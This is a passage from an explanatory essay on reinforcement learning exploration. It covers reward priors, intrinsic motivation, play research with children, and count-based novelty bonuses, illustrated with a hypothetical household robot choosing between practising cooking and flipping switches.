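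An agent that keeps this guarantee is slow to find what an ordinary owner wants. Suppose each episode can end in one of 1,000 dishes or one of 1,048,576 switch patterns. Uniform search takes about 1.05 million episodes on average to find any particular dish or pattern. If the owner wants a dish with probability 99%, and all dishes are equally likely, the square-root rule finds the right dish in about 4,300 episodes on average and a particular switch pattern in about 1.37 million. Compared with uniform search, it finds dishes almost 250 times faster and takes only 31% longer to find patterns.

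Gupta and colleagues proved the result for worlds without randomness and for agents that don't remember which goals they have already ruled out. They extended it to tasks that reward only one exact sequence of states and actions, where the agent should explore all sequences uniformly. This also gives a guarantee for ordinary rewards, but it is generally loose.

Eysenbach and colleagues also found a worst-case argument for skill discovery. When an agent picks skills at random according to their learned probabilities, it visits each state with some average frequency. They proved that this distribution of visits is the best starting point for adapting to a reward chosen by an adversary. The best starting point is the one that minimises the reward the agent still misses after adapting, plus a penalty for how far it had to move from its starting distribution. The proof assumes that the agent can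 directly change how often it visits each state, but real agents change the parameters of a policy and have to learn from experience how that affects where they go.

### What the dynamics contribute

A white-noise prior contains no information about which tasks matter, but Ollivier argues that an agent can still learn meaningful representations under it because the environment's dynamics are informative. The example with 100 states doesn't show this because the agent can jump anywhere. Suppose instead that the states form two loops of 50, and the agent chooses one at the start and stays in it forever. The rewards are still independent, but the agent can't collect the reward from one state without collecting those from the other 49 in its loop, so only the average reward of each loop matters. A single feature, positive on one loop and negative on the other, lets the agent choose correctly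 for every reward function. The agent then earns about 0.08 per step on average, and no agent could do better.

Gupta and colleagues argue similarly that practice on generically invented tasks can give an agent an advantage on real ones, despite what "no free lunch" theorems might seem to imply, because the dynamics stay the same when the task changes. In their experiments, a moving point, a simulated cheetah and a simulated ant all learned new tasks faster after practising on tasks proposed by DIAYN than from scratch. Rewards from an untrained, randomly initialised neural network also helped the point and the ant. Practice on hand-designed tasks was sometimes better, especially for the ant, but when those tasks were badly chosen it was often worse than practice on the automatic ones.

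Further support comes from forward-backward representations, which model how often different policies visit each state in the long run. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that Touati and colleagues used them to produce policies for unseen control tasks, and that these policies performed about 80% as well as leading methods trained fully on each task.

These successes involve simulated movement, where physics prevents most combinations of positions and speeds, and the test tasks are things like walking, running and reaching a place. By contrast, the robot can set the switch panel to any pattern and leave it there. The panel is therefore more like the 100 freely reachable states than the two loops, and its dynamics give the robot no reason to prefer cooking.

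### Training on tasks that behaviour can affect

Even for simulated bodies, equal treatment can go badly wrong. Methods based on successor features usually train on task codes drawn uniformly from all directions in feature space. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, argue that most of these directions have little to do with anything the agent can achieve. If J(π,z) is the return of policy π on task z and there are d features, they proved that

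$$\mathbb{E}_z\left[\mathrm{Var}_\pi\, J(\pi,z)\right] = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\lambda_i$$

Each λ measures how much policies differ along one direction of feature space. If the sum stays bounded as d grows, the average difference between a good policy and a bad one shrinks towards zero. A perfect learner wouldn't be affected, because shrinking a reward doesn't change which policy is best. But a neural network learns from noisy estimates, and the noise can swamp small differences.

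Bendib and colleagues tested this on a simulated cheetah, walker and quadruped, using seven ways of learning features. With uniform task codes, performance often fell rapidly beyond 100 dimensions, and the cheetah and walker almost failed completely at 750 and 1,000. They then drew the codes from a distribution fitted to stretches of recorded behaviour, so that each training task pointed in a direction the agent could move. This improved performance by 20% on average and made it decline much less at high dimensions.

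It also makes the reward prior depend on how the agent explored. For example, a robot that had mostly flipped switches would mostly invent tasks involving switches. Bendib and colleagues mainly used data from a program that sought out unfamiliar states, and they warn that their method may neglect behaviour that is possible but rare in the data. They tested only movement tasks.

### Mixed priors and variance penalties

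To avoid narrow features, Ollivier first suggests mixing priors. The agent's score is an average over the prior, so training can alternate between steps for different priors while keeping one set of features and policies. Goal-reaching rewards discourage narrow features because a goal can be anywhere, and a feature that is zero in almost every state would not cover most goals.

*Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings* (2024) trains an agent on random reward functions and describes the choice of prior over them as an open design decision. Di Ventura and colleagues report that the paper's mixture contains goals, weighted sums of features and the outputs of random neural networks. They add that how well such agents generalise depends critically on how the prior covers plausible tasks. Ollivier thinks mixing should help but says it is unclear how much. But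 performance generally fell when Bendib and colleagues mixed uniform tasks back into their behaviour-based ones, though they didn't test the mixtures that Ollivier recommends.

The other remedy is to penalise variation in the agent's performance from one reward to another. The original score counts only the average, so it doesn't penalise the agent for spending all its time in one state. Suppose the agent knows only that the rewards in different states are independent, each with standard deviation 1. If it spends all its time in one state, its average reward per step has a standard deviation of 1, but if it divides its time evenly among 100 states, the standard deviation falls to 0.1. Ollivier proved that under white noise, with linear features, a variance penalty amounts to a penalty on concentrating time in a few states, adjusted for what the task code reveals. How to build this into every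 training method is not obvious, though Ollivier finds it simpler with forward-backward representations.

Both remedies encourage the agent to cover more states, but neither makes cooking more likely than flipping switches.

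## Can practising arbitrary goals be worth the effort?

In an hour at the switch panel, the robot might learn something about moving its arm, or about planning, that helps it cook later. The hour is wasted only if the robot learns just a pattern of switches. People often set themselves pointless targets, such as walking down a street without stepping on the cracks, and some psychologists think the habit is valuable.

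### Children who make their tasks harder

In *Not Playing by the Rules*, Chu and Schulz (2023) gave children a choice between an easy way of doing something and a needlessly hard one. In one experiment, 38 four- and five-year-olds visited two rooms. The first room had a cup of pencils on a low desk, and more pencils stuck to the wall beside it at three heights. Children could reach the lowest ones easily, but had to stretch for the middle ones and jump for the highest. In the other room, a box of stickers sat at the centre of a spiral of coloured dots and tape on the carpet.

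Each child did an errand in one room and played a game in the other. For the errand, the experimenter said she needed a pencil or some stickers and asked for help. For the game, she said she had paperwork to do and suggested a game of trying to get them. Chu and Schulz counted children as making extra effort if they took any pencil from the wall, or approached the stickers in any way other than walking or running straight to them. On the errand, 31 of the 38 children took the easy option, while in the game 25 made the extra effort.

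In another experiment, children searched for a ball that was equally likely to be in a single drawer or somewhere in a set of twelve, so it made sense to open the single drawer first. In a second version, they looked for a button that played music, on a toy with two buttons or a toy with eight. In both versions, the children wanted what they were looking for so they could play, using the ball on a ramp or the music to make a puppet dance. This addressed the concern that children are efficient only when they are helping an adult.

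| Task | Age | Costly choice on an errand | Costly choice in a game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pencils | 4–5 | 7 of 19 | 13 of 19 |
| Stickers | 4–5 | 0 of 19 | 12 of 19 |
| Search | 4–5 | 9 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Search, repeated with new children | 4–5 | 10 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Search | 3 | 17 of 29 | 22 of 29 |

Taken alone, the differences for pencils and for three-year-olds could each be chance, but the other differences are too large for that. Most of the older children also knew they were choosing the harder search. When the experimenter asked which side would be easier if they "really wanted" to find the target, about three quarters picked the smaller one, including most of those who had just chosen to play with the larger. Only 12 of the 29 three-year-olds picked the smaller one, so they may not have understood the difference.

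The children who chose a harder task went about it efficiently. All 13 who took a pencil from the wall during the game reached straight up for it, and 11 of the 12 who took a roundabout route to the stickers kept to the spiral. One child walked the spiral five times, at one point taking the stickers and putting them back before another lap.

Chu and Schulz call this behaviour conditionally rational, meaning rational given goals and costs the child has made up. Adults do it too. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, mentions a man who set a record by visiting 46,495 pubs. That goal serves no practical need, but reaching it takes years of sensible planning.

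The experiments are limited because an adult suggested each game and the rooms contained obvious ways to make the task harder. More importantly for our question, Chu and Schulz measured what the children chose, not whether they were better at anything afterwards.

### What a made-up problem might be good for

Chu and Schulz suggest that play benefits thinking more than learning. Useful rewards and chances to gain information are often rare, so a mind that waits for them has little to work on. A made-up goal provides a problem right away. "Get the stickers" takes no thought, but "get the stickers without leaving the tape" takes a plan, and the problem is small enough for a child to solve.

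*In praise of folly* (Chu, Tenenbaum and Schulz, 2024) argues that even a foolish or impossible goal contains information about what would count as success, so a person can use it to judge plans and reject bad ones. The plans she makes this way can remain useful after she gives up the goal. A child who crosses the dining room without touching the floor has to work out which chairs will take her weight, and she can later use that knowledge to reach a high shelf. Other people can also adopt a plan without caring why anyone first made it.

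Goals that look useless even for learning may also be worth pursuing. Someone who always explores where they expect to gain the most information is relying on what they already know about exploring, and may never discover a better way to do it. Taking on odd burdens and pursuing odd rewards leads a person to try new ways of exploring, which may teach them things they had no reason to expect. *The Adaptive Value of Stubborn Goals* (Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, 2026) adds a reason to stick with a goal after choosing it, because commitment can sustain motivation when no reward is in sight.

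Gershman reads the same experiments differently. The result of a jump is harder to predict than the result of taking a pencil from a cup, so children learn more about their own abilities from jumping. This fits Gershman's proposal that agents choose goals by expected prediction error, roughly how much better than expected they will do. On this reading, play is a form of learning after all. It is hard to see what a child would learn from a fifth lap of the spiral, but the experiments can't settle the matter because nobody measured what the children expected or learned.

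Chu and Schulz describe their account of play's purpose as speculative, and the evidence on later benefits is discouraging. The encyclopedia article *Play* (Schulz, 2025) reports that kittens raised without toys hunt as well in adulthood as kittens raised with them. How much a young meerkat plays doesn't predict how well it later hunts or defends territory, and there is little evidence that pretend play improves children's language, self-control or social skills. Children do draw correct conclusions from what they discover during play, so play can teach them something at the time. But none of this tests the larger claim that people who invent problems get better at inventing solutions.

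### Practice on random puzzles

Researchers can measure how practising arbitrary goals affects a machine's performance on later tasks. In *Kinetix*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) did this with tens of millions of generated puzzles in a simulated two-dimensional world. Each puzzle is a random assembly of circles, polygons, joints, motors and thrusters, and the agent has to make a green shape touch a blue one while keeping the green shape away from any red ones. The goals are arbitrary in that nobody needs a solution to any particular puzzle.

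The agent practised for five billion steps. Matthews and colleagues then tested it on levels from a set of 74 that people had designed, including versions of pinball, a lunar lander and several walking robots. The agent had never trained on these levels, but with no further practice it solved most of the small ones and some of the medium ones. On the large levels it improved slowly and unevenly.

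They also let the agent practise on each large level and compared it with new agents that trained on that level alone. Overall, the agent already trained on random puzzles did better after the same amount of practice on the level. On hard versions of two standard tests, in which a simulated body hops or walks, the pretrained agent failed at first but became competent with practice, which the new agents never did consistently. On one level, where the agent steers with thrusters around large obstacles, the earlier training slowed learning.

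The most striking case is Car-Ramp, where a car has to back away from its target to gain enough speed to jump a gap, and loses reward while it does so. Problems like this are often used to argue for novelty search, which rewards new behaviour instead of progress. Agents trained only on Car-Ramp never reached the target in a billion steps. The agent trained on random puzzles succeeded about 5% of the time without having seen the level before. That gave it enough successes to learn from, and a little practice made it reliable. Matthews and colleagues stress that general practice beat heavy training on the level itself in this way for only two of the 74 levels.

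The comparison includes only practice on the target level and leaves out the five billion steps that came before, or about 68 million for each of the 74 levels. That much practice may be worthwhile in a fast simulator, but a household robot taking one step per second would need 158 years to complete all five billion steps.

More recent work applies the idea to software. In *Scaling Synthetic Task Generation for Agents via Exploration* (2025), a system called AutoPlay explores phone and desktop applications, invents tasks that can be done in them, and uses those tasks to train agents. The largest agent's average success rate on standard benchmarks was 4.8% higher than that of the system that had carried out the invented tasks to produce its training data, but a rival trained partly on data labelled by people did better on the desktop benchmark. However, AutoPlay's tasks are much less arbitrary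 than switch patterns, since they come from what the applications are built to do.

### When skill at some goals implies knowledge for others

There is also a theoretical reason to expect arbitrary practice to be useful. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent can't be good at a wide range of goals with several steps unless its policy contains an accurate model of its world. Let P be the true probability that an action in some state leads to a particular next state, and $\hat{P}$ an estimate worked out entirely from the agent's choices. Then

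$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Here n is the largest number of sub-goals the agent can handle in a row. The failure rate δ is the largest fraction by which the agent's chance of success may fall below the best possible chance. If P is 0.5 and the agent is perfect (δ = 0), the error is at most 0.1 when n is 51 and at most 0.05 when n is 201. Even if the agent has only half the best possible chance of success (δ = 0.5), the error is at most 0.1 when n is 101.

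In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals that can't both be achieved. Suppose the robot can aim for its latch to open either more than 30 times in 100 tries or at most 30 times. If the robot is competent, its choice shows which outcome it believes is more likely, and that belief is correct. Repeating the choice with other thresholds narrows down the probability that the latch opens.

None of these goals needs to be useful in itself. The proof requires competence at only a small set of them, and an accurate model is in principle enough to plan for any task in the same world. Practising arbitrary goals could therefore prepare an agent for goals that people care about. Richens and colleagues also proved that goals concerning only the next state don't have this effect. An agent can be perfect at all of them while its choices give no information about the probabilities.

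The theorem is about what can be learned from an agent's choices, but the agent itself may be unable to use that information on a new task. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other. The second assumption fails in a kitchen, for example, because a broken egg can't be put back together. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state, and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to build a model.

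### The latch and the switches

The skills the robot can reuse in a later task depend on what that task has in common with the one it practised. To open the toolbox, it has to find the latch, grip it, push with the right force and correct itself when it slips. Opening jars and oven doors takes much of the same skill, so an owner who never uses the toolbox could still benefit from the robot's practice.

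The first switch is useful as well, since the robot learns to reach for a small object and press it, and the stove may have buttons. By the twentieth switch there is little left to learn, and knowing the panel doesn't help the robot understand food. The theorem implies that a robot that can carry out long sequences of switch patterns must have a good model of the panel, but it may still have no model of the kitchen.

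Suppose the robot takes three hours to learn the latch, and this practice saves 15 minutes on each later job that needs a similar movement. The robot recovers the three hours after 12 such jobs. Practising switch patterns for three more hours would save no time on any of them. If the robot knew it would have to open jars, it would probably do better to spend the three hours practising on jars.

Experiments also show that some kinds of practice transfer better than others. *Task Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning-based NAS Agents through Transfer Learning* (2024) trained agents to design neural networks for one task and then moved them to another. After a million steps of further training, every transferred agent was ahead of agents that had started from scratch. But agents that had begun with recognising objects or labelling the parts of an image tended to do better than those that had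 begun with reconstructing images or working out the layout of a room. Transfer can also fail to help. In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, agents were first trained without rewards on poor data, and when they were then given better data, they learned no faster than agents that started from scratch.

The successes above also depended on some selection of goals. The children didn't pick at random from everything they could do with a pencil, and Chu and Schulz doubt that random behaviour would teach much when rewards are rare. Most of the random puzzles in *Kinetix* were trivial or impossible. Matthews and colleagues first threw out any that the agent could solve by doing nothing. They then had the agent try many of the rest and trained it on those with the highest value of p(1−p), where p is its success rate. This value is zero if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and highest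 if it succeeds half the time.

Such a filter removes goals that are too easy or too hard, and it works in *Kinetix* because almost any puzzle of moderate difficulty teaches something about the same physics. In the robot's house, the filter could still select the panel, because a pattern that the robot manages to set half the time would get the highest possible score.

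## Who decides which future tasks are worth anticipating?

To leave the panel alone, the robot needs to know which tasks are likely, as well as how difficult each goal is. A designer could provide this information, or the robot could try to infer it from its own experience or from records of what people do. Animals seem to be born with some of it.

### Searching for a good intrinsic reward

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, treat the choice of reward as a search problem. They start with a fitness function F, which scores an agent's whole life, and a probability distribution P over the worlds it might live in. The optimal reward function is the one that leads the agent to the highest average fitness:

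$$r^*_A = \arg\max_{r \in R_A} \; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\,E\rangle}\left[F(h)\right]$$

Here A is the agent, with its learning method and limitations, and $R_A$ is the set of reward functions it could use. The score of a reward function r is the average of F(h) over many lifetimes. In each lifetime, the agent learns from r in a world E drawn from P, and h is the resulting history.

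The set $R_A$ includes rewards based on fitness alone, so the optimal reward can't do worse than these. To find out whether it does better, Singh and colleagues built a small world that resembles the robot's week alone. A simulated animal lived on a six-by-six grid with boxes in two of the four corners. To eat, it had to open a closed box and catch the prey inside on the next step, before the prey escaped. Its fitness was the number of meals it ate in its life. In one version, it lived for 20,000 steps, but the boxes were empty for the first 10,000.

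They tried 54,000 reward functions, which could depend only on the animal's hunger and the state of the two boxes. The best one rewarded eating, but it also penalized the animal slightly less for opening a box while hungry than for most other hungry moments (−0.01 instead of −0.05). Because of this, the animal played with the boxes while they were empty. When the food arrived, it already knew where the boxes were and how to open them, and over its life it ate more than an animal with the best reward function based only on eating. Some other reward functions made the animal open boxes even more often, but it didn't take the time to eat.

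In a second experiment, a simulated bird looked for a worm at the end of one of three corridors. Whenever it ate the worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor, out of sight until the bird got there. A bird rewarded only for eating ate about one worm in 10,000 steps. A bird that moved at random ate about 61, and one with the best reward function ate about 409. The best function gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to actions the bird hadn't taken recently in the same situation. The bird rewarded only for eating did so badly because its model of the world didn't include the past, so it kept predicting food where it had found food before and got stuck.

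In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) gave the bird a better model, which kept track of the corridors it had already checked. This bird ate 0.115 worms per step with no added reward, compared with 0.075 for the limited bird with the best added reward. In another version, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. The added reward helped at moderate planning depths and made no difference once the bird could plan eight steps, which was enough to reach any worm. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a reward that differs from the designer's.

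If they are right, a good intrinsic reward contains no information about what matters beyond what F and P already contain. It helps an agent that can't work out what F and P imply.

### What evolution does for animals

Nobody had to write down P for animals. Each generation lived in a sample of possible worlds, and animals whose inborn rewards served them badly tended to leave fewer descendants. Singh and colleagues think exploration and play became enjoyable this way. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have much chance to learn that exploring leads to food.

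A machine has no ancestors, so a designer has to choose F, P and the set of candidate rewards. Even the boxes experiment needed many such choices. Singh and colleagues set the rate at which open boxes closed so that running between the two boxes would usually beat waiting at one. They also allowed the reward to depend on whether a box was open. Otherwise, the search couldn't have found a reward for opening boxes.

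A robot manufacturer could run a similar search over thousands of simulated houses and owners. It might find a reward that makes the robot handle food and ignore switches, even if nobody could have written that reward by hand. But somebody would have to decide what the simulated owners ask for. If half of them wanted switch patterns, the search would favour a reward for flipping switches.

The designer has to know what future tasks will have in common, but doesn't have to anticipate the details of each one. In the boxes experiment, every world required the animal to open boxes, so the reward could encourage that. The boxes' locations varied between worlds, so the animal had to learn them during its life. Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, value intrinsic motivation because it can prepare an agent for tasks whose details nobody knows beforehand.

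The search can also take a lot of computation. Trying each of 54,000 reward functions in 200 lives of 20,000 steps takes 216 billion steps, even in a world with only 36 squares.

### A rule for choosing goals is also a goal

If the designer refuses to rank the tasks and tells the robot to choose its own goals, the robot needs a rule for choosing, such as "practise whatever you are improving at fastest". But that rule already gives the robot the goal of improving quickly, which somebody preferred to other goals, such as seeing new things. To choose between such rules, the robot would need another rule for comparing them, and somebody would have to choose that one too. The designer can add more levels, but the robot still won't have chosen the top rule.

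The obvious reply is that the regress stops at something nobody chose by a rule. For animals, it stops at natural selection, which has no goals. This explains how an animal can have goals without having chosen a first one, but it doesn't show that those goals are good, especially if the animal's environment differs from that of its ancestors. For a robot, the regress stops at the designer, whose choice may not suit a particular owner.

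Another answer is to derive the goals from the agent's own state. The rule stays fixed, but the goals it selects depend on what the agent has met, learned and failed at. Gershman's proposal that agents choose goals by expected prediction error is one such rule. The designer no longer has to list tasks but still has to choose the formula, and two robots with different formulas could spend the week very differently in the same house.

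The choice of rule may matter little, since sensible rules might lead to much the same behaviour. Some researchers have tested this by simulation.

### Ranking by the chance of meeting something again

One way to rank what to learn is by how useful it would be. Dubey and Griffiths (2017), in *A rational analysis of curiosity*, proposed that people are curious about whatever would most increase the usefulness of what they know. They developed the idea in *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity* (2020), in which an agent will meet some things again and earns a reward each time it responds to them correctly. It can't learn the right response to everything, so it should study the things for which the expected improvement in its response, multiplied by the chance of meeting them again, is highest.

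Suppose each look at an object removes a quarter of the agent's remaining uncertainty about it. The first look removes 0.25 of the original uncertainty, the third removes 0.14, and the tenth removes 0.02. If all objects are equally likely to turn up again, the agent should look at something new.

Now suppose that an object's chance of turning up again is proportional to one plus the number of times the agent has met it. The new object still scores 0.25, but the object the agent has met twice scores 3 × 0.14, or 0.42, and the one it has met nine times scores about 0.19. The agent should now prefer a moderately familiar object.

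Dubey and Griffiths use this reasoning to reconcile two traditions in psychology, one holding that novelty arouses curiosity and the other that moderate uncertainty does. Each can be right in a different environment. *On the interplay of curiosity, confidence, and importance in knowing information* describes their test of the idea, which used 40 trivia questions. Participants rated their curiosity and confidence, then decided for each question whether to wait ten seconds for the answer. Later they had to answer ten of the questions. Dubey and Griffiths report that the results confirmed their predictions.

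The agent still needs to know what it will meet again. Karni, Mattar and colleagues (2025), in *A Rational Information Gathering Account of Infant Habituation*, estimate this from the agent's own past:

$$V(s) = \text{gain}(s) \times \text{need}(s), \qquad p_s = \frac{n_s + 1}{\sum_j (n_j + 1)}$$

Gain is how much the agent would learn from looking at an object s, and need is the number of times it expects to meet s again, with later meetings counting for less. Need rises with $p_s$, the estimated chance that the next thing the agent meets will be s, which depends on $n_s$, the number of times it has already met s. As an object becomes familiar, need rises and gain falls, so the object's value first grows and then shrinks. Karni and colleagues use this to explain reports that infants who have seen a picture a few times briefly prefer it, then switch to preferring new ones. The evidence for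 that early preference is mixed, and their paper presents a model but no new data.

This is a serious attempt to get a ranking from the agent's own state, but it suits a baby better than a robot in an empty house. Other people and the surroundings determine much of what a baby sees, so what it has seen often is a fair guide to what it will see again. The robot largely chooses what it meets. If it spends Monday at the panel, its estimated need for the panel will be high on Tuesday. Karni and colleagues also assume that a given amount of information is equally useful whatever it concerns, so for the same amount of information, eggs can rank above switches only if their estimated need is higher. The robot would estimate need better if it watched the owner at home for a day before the week began.

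### Weighing usefulness against bits

Even when a task is worth preparing for, the agent has to decide how well to learn it. Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *Deciding What to Learn*, study an agent that chooses its own learning target, meaning what it tries to find out about the world. Their agent looks for a target action Ã that minimises

$$I_t(\mathcal{E};\tilde{A}) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_t\left[\left(\bar{r}(A_*) - \bar{r}(\tilde{A})\right)^2\right]$$

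The first term is the number of bits the agent must still learn about its environment $\mathcal{E}$ to identify the target action. The second is the expected squared shortfall in average reward, compared with the best action $A_*$. The designer sets β, which determines how many bits are worth learning to reduce the shortfall.

Suppose the robot can hold a knife in 1,024 ways, each equally likely to be the best. Finding the best grip takes 10 bits. Suppose also that the grips fall into eight families of equal size, and that a standard grip from the right family earns only 0.1 less than the best grip. Finding the right family takes 3 bits. This is 7 fewer bits, but using the standard grip adds 0.01β to the second term, so the robot should settle for finding the right family if β is below 700.

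The agent doesn't fix its target once and for all. At each step it draws a sample of worlds that fit its experience so far, computes the best trade-off for them, picks one of these worlds at random and acts on the target for that world. Arumugam and Van Roy proved that if β is T/Γ, the agent's total expected loss over about T steps is at most

$$2\sqrt{\Gamma\,T\,I(\mathcal{E};\tilde{A})} + 2T\varepsilon$$

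for every possible target Ã. Here ε is the root-mean-square shortfall of that target, and Γ is an upper limit on the squared loss the agent accepts per bit it learns. The guarantee covers simple targets as well as the best action, without anyone telling the agent which target to use. Since β grows with T, an agent that will use a skill for longer should learn it more thoroughly. If Γ is 1 in the knife example, the robot should look for the single best grip only if it expects to use the knife more than 700 times.

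In simulations with many actions to choose from, a low β made the agent act almost at random, while a high β made it behave like Thompson sampling, a standard method that always aims for the best action. At some values in between, it found the best action faster than Thompson sampling did. Arumugam and Van Roy also let the agent set β itself, by recomputing it from its current beliefs. This helped a lot in one test with 50 actions and slightly in another. The 2021 sequel, *The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn*, combines such learning targets with a method that chooses actions based on the information they provide.

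However, these agents can estimate the shortfall because they receive rewards while they learn, whereas the robot gets no reward until its owner returns. It could average the shortfall over a reward prior, but somebody would have to supply that prior, and a prior that favours nothing, such as white noise, gives the robot no reason to study knives before switches. The theory also covers only choices without delayed consequences, so it doesn't apply to most cooking.

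### Pruning a long list of goals

A designer who can't specify the useful goals may still be able to specify a huge set that contains them. In *Scaling Goal-based Exploration via Pruning Proto-goals*, Bagaria and Schaul (2023) start from such a set and let the agent narrow it down. In one game, the candidate goals are words that might appear in the game's messages. The game has thousands of possible messages, and most are irrelevant to the task.

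The agent first discards goals it has never seen happen and goals it probably can't reach. To find goals outside its control, it estimates how often it would reach each goal if it tried to, and how often if it tried to avoid it. If the two estimates are nearly equal, it discards the goal. Sunny weather, for example, fails this test. The agent then draws from the remaining goals with probability proportional to

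$$u(g) = R(g) + \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(g)}}$$

where R(g) is the average task reward it has received when reaching g, and N(g) is the number of times it has reached g. When it can reach two goals at least 60% of the time, it adds their combination to the candidates.

In the game with text messages, the agent had to push boulders into a river to make a bridge. It picked up the goal "water", then the combination "boulder and water". It did better than the same learning system without the goals in all six versions tested. In a puzzle game where players rearrange words to change the rules, it solved a level that a much stronger exploration system failed to solve within 200 million frames.

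For the household robot, this method would remove the static on the screen, which the robot can't control. It would keep the panel, because the robot can reach every switch position and any pattern it has rarely set scores highly for novelty. Once the robot had mastered the 40 goals of putting a single switch up or down, it could add 760 pairs, then larger patterns. Only R(g) could rank cooking above these, but it is zero for every goal until the owner comes back. That is a concern because in the puzzle game, the agent never solved the level when it never acted on the task reward during training.

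### Human movement as a reward prior

A designer can collect records of what people do instead of describing what they want. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) did this for a simulated human body with 69 control signals. It used 8,902 recorded motions, about 29 hours, including walking, dancing and greeting. The recordings contained positions but no task labels, rewards or control signals.

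Their agent learns forward-backward representations, which let it compute a policy directly from a new reward. During training, it also earns a bonus when its movements are hard to tell apart from the recorded ones. It practises task codes drawn from a mixture of the recorded motions, states it has reached, and uniformly random directions. This mixture is effectively a reward prior, because it gives extra weight to things people do and some weight to everything else.

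Tirinzoni and colleagues then tested the agent, without further training, on 45 reward functions, 50 poses to reach, and motions to copy. Across all measures, it achieved 73.4% of the performance of the best methods that train separately for each task. On the reward functions it achieved 61%, or 72% with a larger network. It reached poses only 48% as reliably as the method trained for that task, but its success rate at copying motions was 88% of the best.

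Fifty people also compared video clips of the agent with clips of the specialist trained on each reward. They judged that the two solved the reward tasks about equally often, although the specialist scored much higher. They found the agent more human-like in 83% of cases and the specialist in 4%. A reward for moving forward doesn't specify how to move, and the recordings help determine that. Human data can therefore supply preferences that the later reward omits, as well as suggest which tasks are likely.

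The agent did poorly on tasks far from the recordings, such as moving on the ground. It also can't handle objects, and Tirinzoni and colleagues had removed motions that involved them. A household robot would need recordings of people cooking, cleaning and opening things. Such recordings would contain few switch patterns, so the robot would have a reason to neglect the panel, even though some owners might have wired the panel to their lights. The recordings would also contain few jobs that people can't do themselves, which an owner might want a robot to do.

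### Do the rules agree?

Who chooses an intrinsic reward matters mainly if some rewards produce better exploration than others. In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025) compared six intrinsic rewards in simulated worlds of rooms and corridors, most with 100 states. Some worlds had a room that was easy to enter and hard to leave, others a room with exits to distant places, and others a room where actions often had random results. They scored each agent on how many states it found, how accurate its model became and how evenly it visited all the states.

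The ranking of rewards depended on both the world and the score. In worlds with a trap-like room and the other states in a line, novelty was among the best rewards for finding states and building an accurate model. When the states branched like a tree, novelty was among the worst, because the agent sometimes followed a known route to a rarely visited state instead of trying a new action. Across 135 kinds of world, information gain was the best single reward on average for finding states and for model accuracy, while novelty was best for visiting states evenly.

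Gruaz and colleagues also tested how soon the agents could reach an extrinsic reward. In the test closest to the robot's situation, the agent explored for 2,000 steps, then learned where the reward was and had to get there using its model. Information gain did best here. Novelty did best when the reward appeared equally late but the agent had to find it. An agent that added the two intrinsic rewards, with half or three quarters of the weight on information gain, came close to the best result in almost every test.

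This is some evidence that a designer can avoid committing to one rule. But the agents had perfect memory and explored small worlds, and all three exploration scores treat every state as equally important. Finding every state is a reasonable aim when there are 100, but not in the robot's house, where the switches multiply the number of states.

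## Can novelty or surprise tell an agent what to explore?

Novelty and surprise depend only on what an agent has already seen and learned, so it can seek them out without a reward prior.

### Counting visits

The simplest reward for novelty is a count bonus. The agent keeps a count N(s) of its visits to each state s and receives

$$r(s) = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

where β sets the size of the bonus. If β is 1, the first visit earns 1, the fourth earns 0.5 and the hundredth earns 0.1. The square root comes from statistics. The typical error in an average shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the bonus follows how uncertain the agent still is about that state.

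Exact counts are little use to an agent that sees through a camera, because it almost never receives the same image twice. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced them with pseudo-counts. Their agent trains a density model, which estimates how probable each image is given the images so far. If the model gives an image probability ρ just before learning from it and ρ′ just after, the pseudo-count is

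$$\hat{N} = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

If observing something once raises the model's probability for it from 1% to 2%, the pseudo-count is about 1. If the probability rises from 1% to 1.1%, the pseudo-count is about 10, since another example changes the model's estimate less after many similar ones. In a game where a chicken crosses a busy road, the pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at first and grew with the number of crossings, even though the cars were in different places each time.

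Bellemare and colleagues added the bonus to the score in five Atari games that are hard to explore. In the most famous of these, *Montezuma's Revenge*, most earlier agents had scored close to zero. Within 50 million frames, the agent with the bonus learned to get through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

With exact counts, the household robot would have a good reason to stay at the switch panel. By flipping one switch per second in the right order, it could make 604,800 different patterns in its week, and each would earn the full bonus, while the hundredth boiled egg would earn a tenth as much.

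### Visiting every state evenly

A count bonus fades as the agent gets to know its world. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, instead look for a policy that keeps visiting all states as evenly as possible. If the policy spends a share d(s) of its time in state s, it should maximise the entropy

$$H(d) = -\sum_s d(s)\,\log d(s)$$

which is highest when all the shares are equal. Their algorithm builds a mixture of policies:

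1. Estimate how often the current mixture visits each state.
2. Give each state a reward of roughly −log d(s), so that rarely visited states are worth more.
3. Find a good policy for this reward with an ordinary reinforcement learning method.
4. Add the policy to the mixture with a small weight, and start again.

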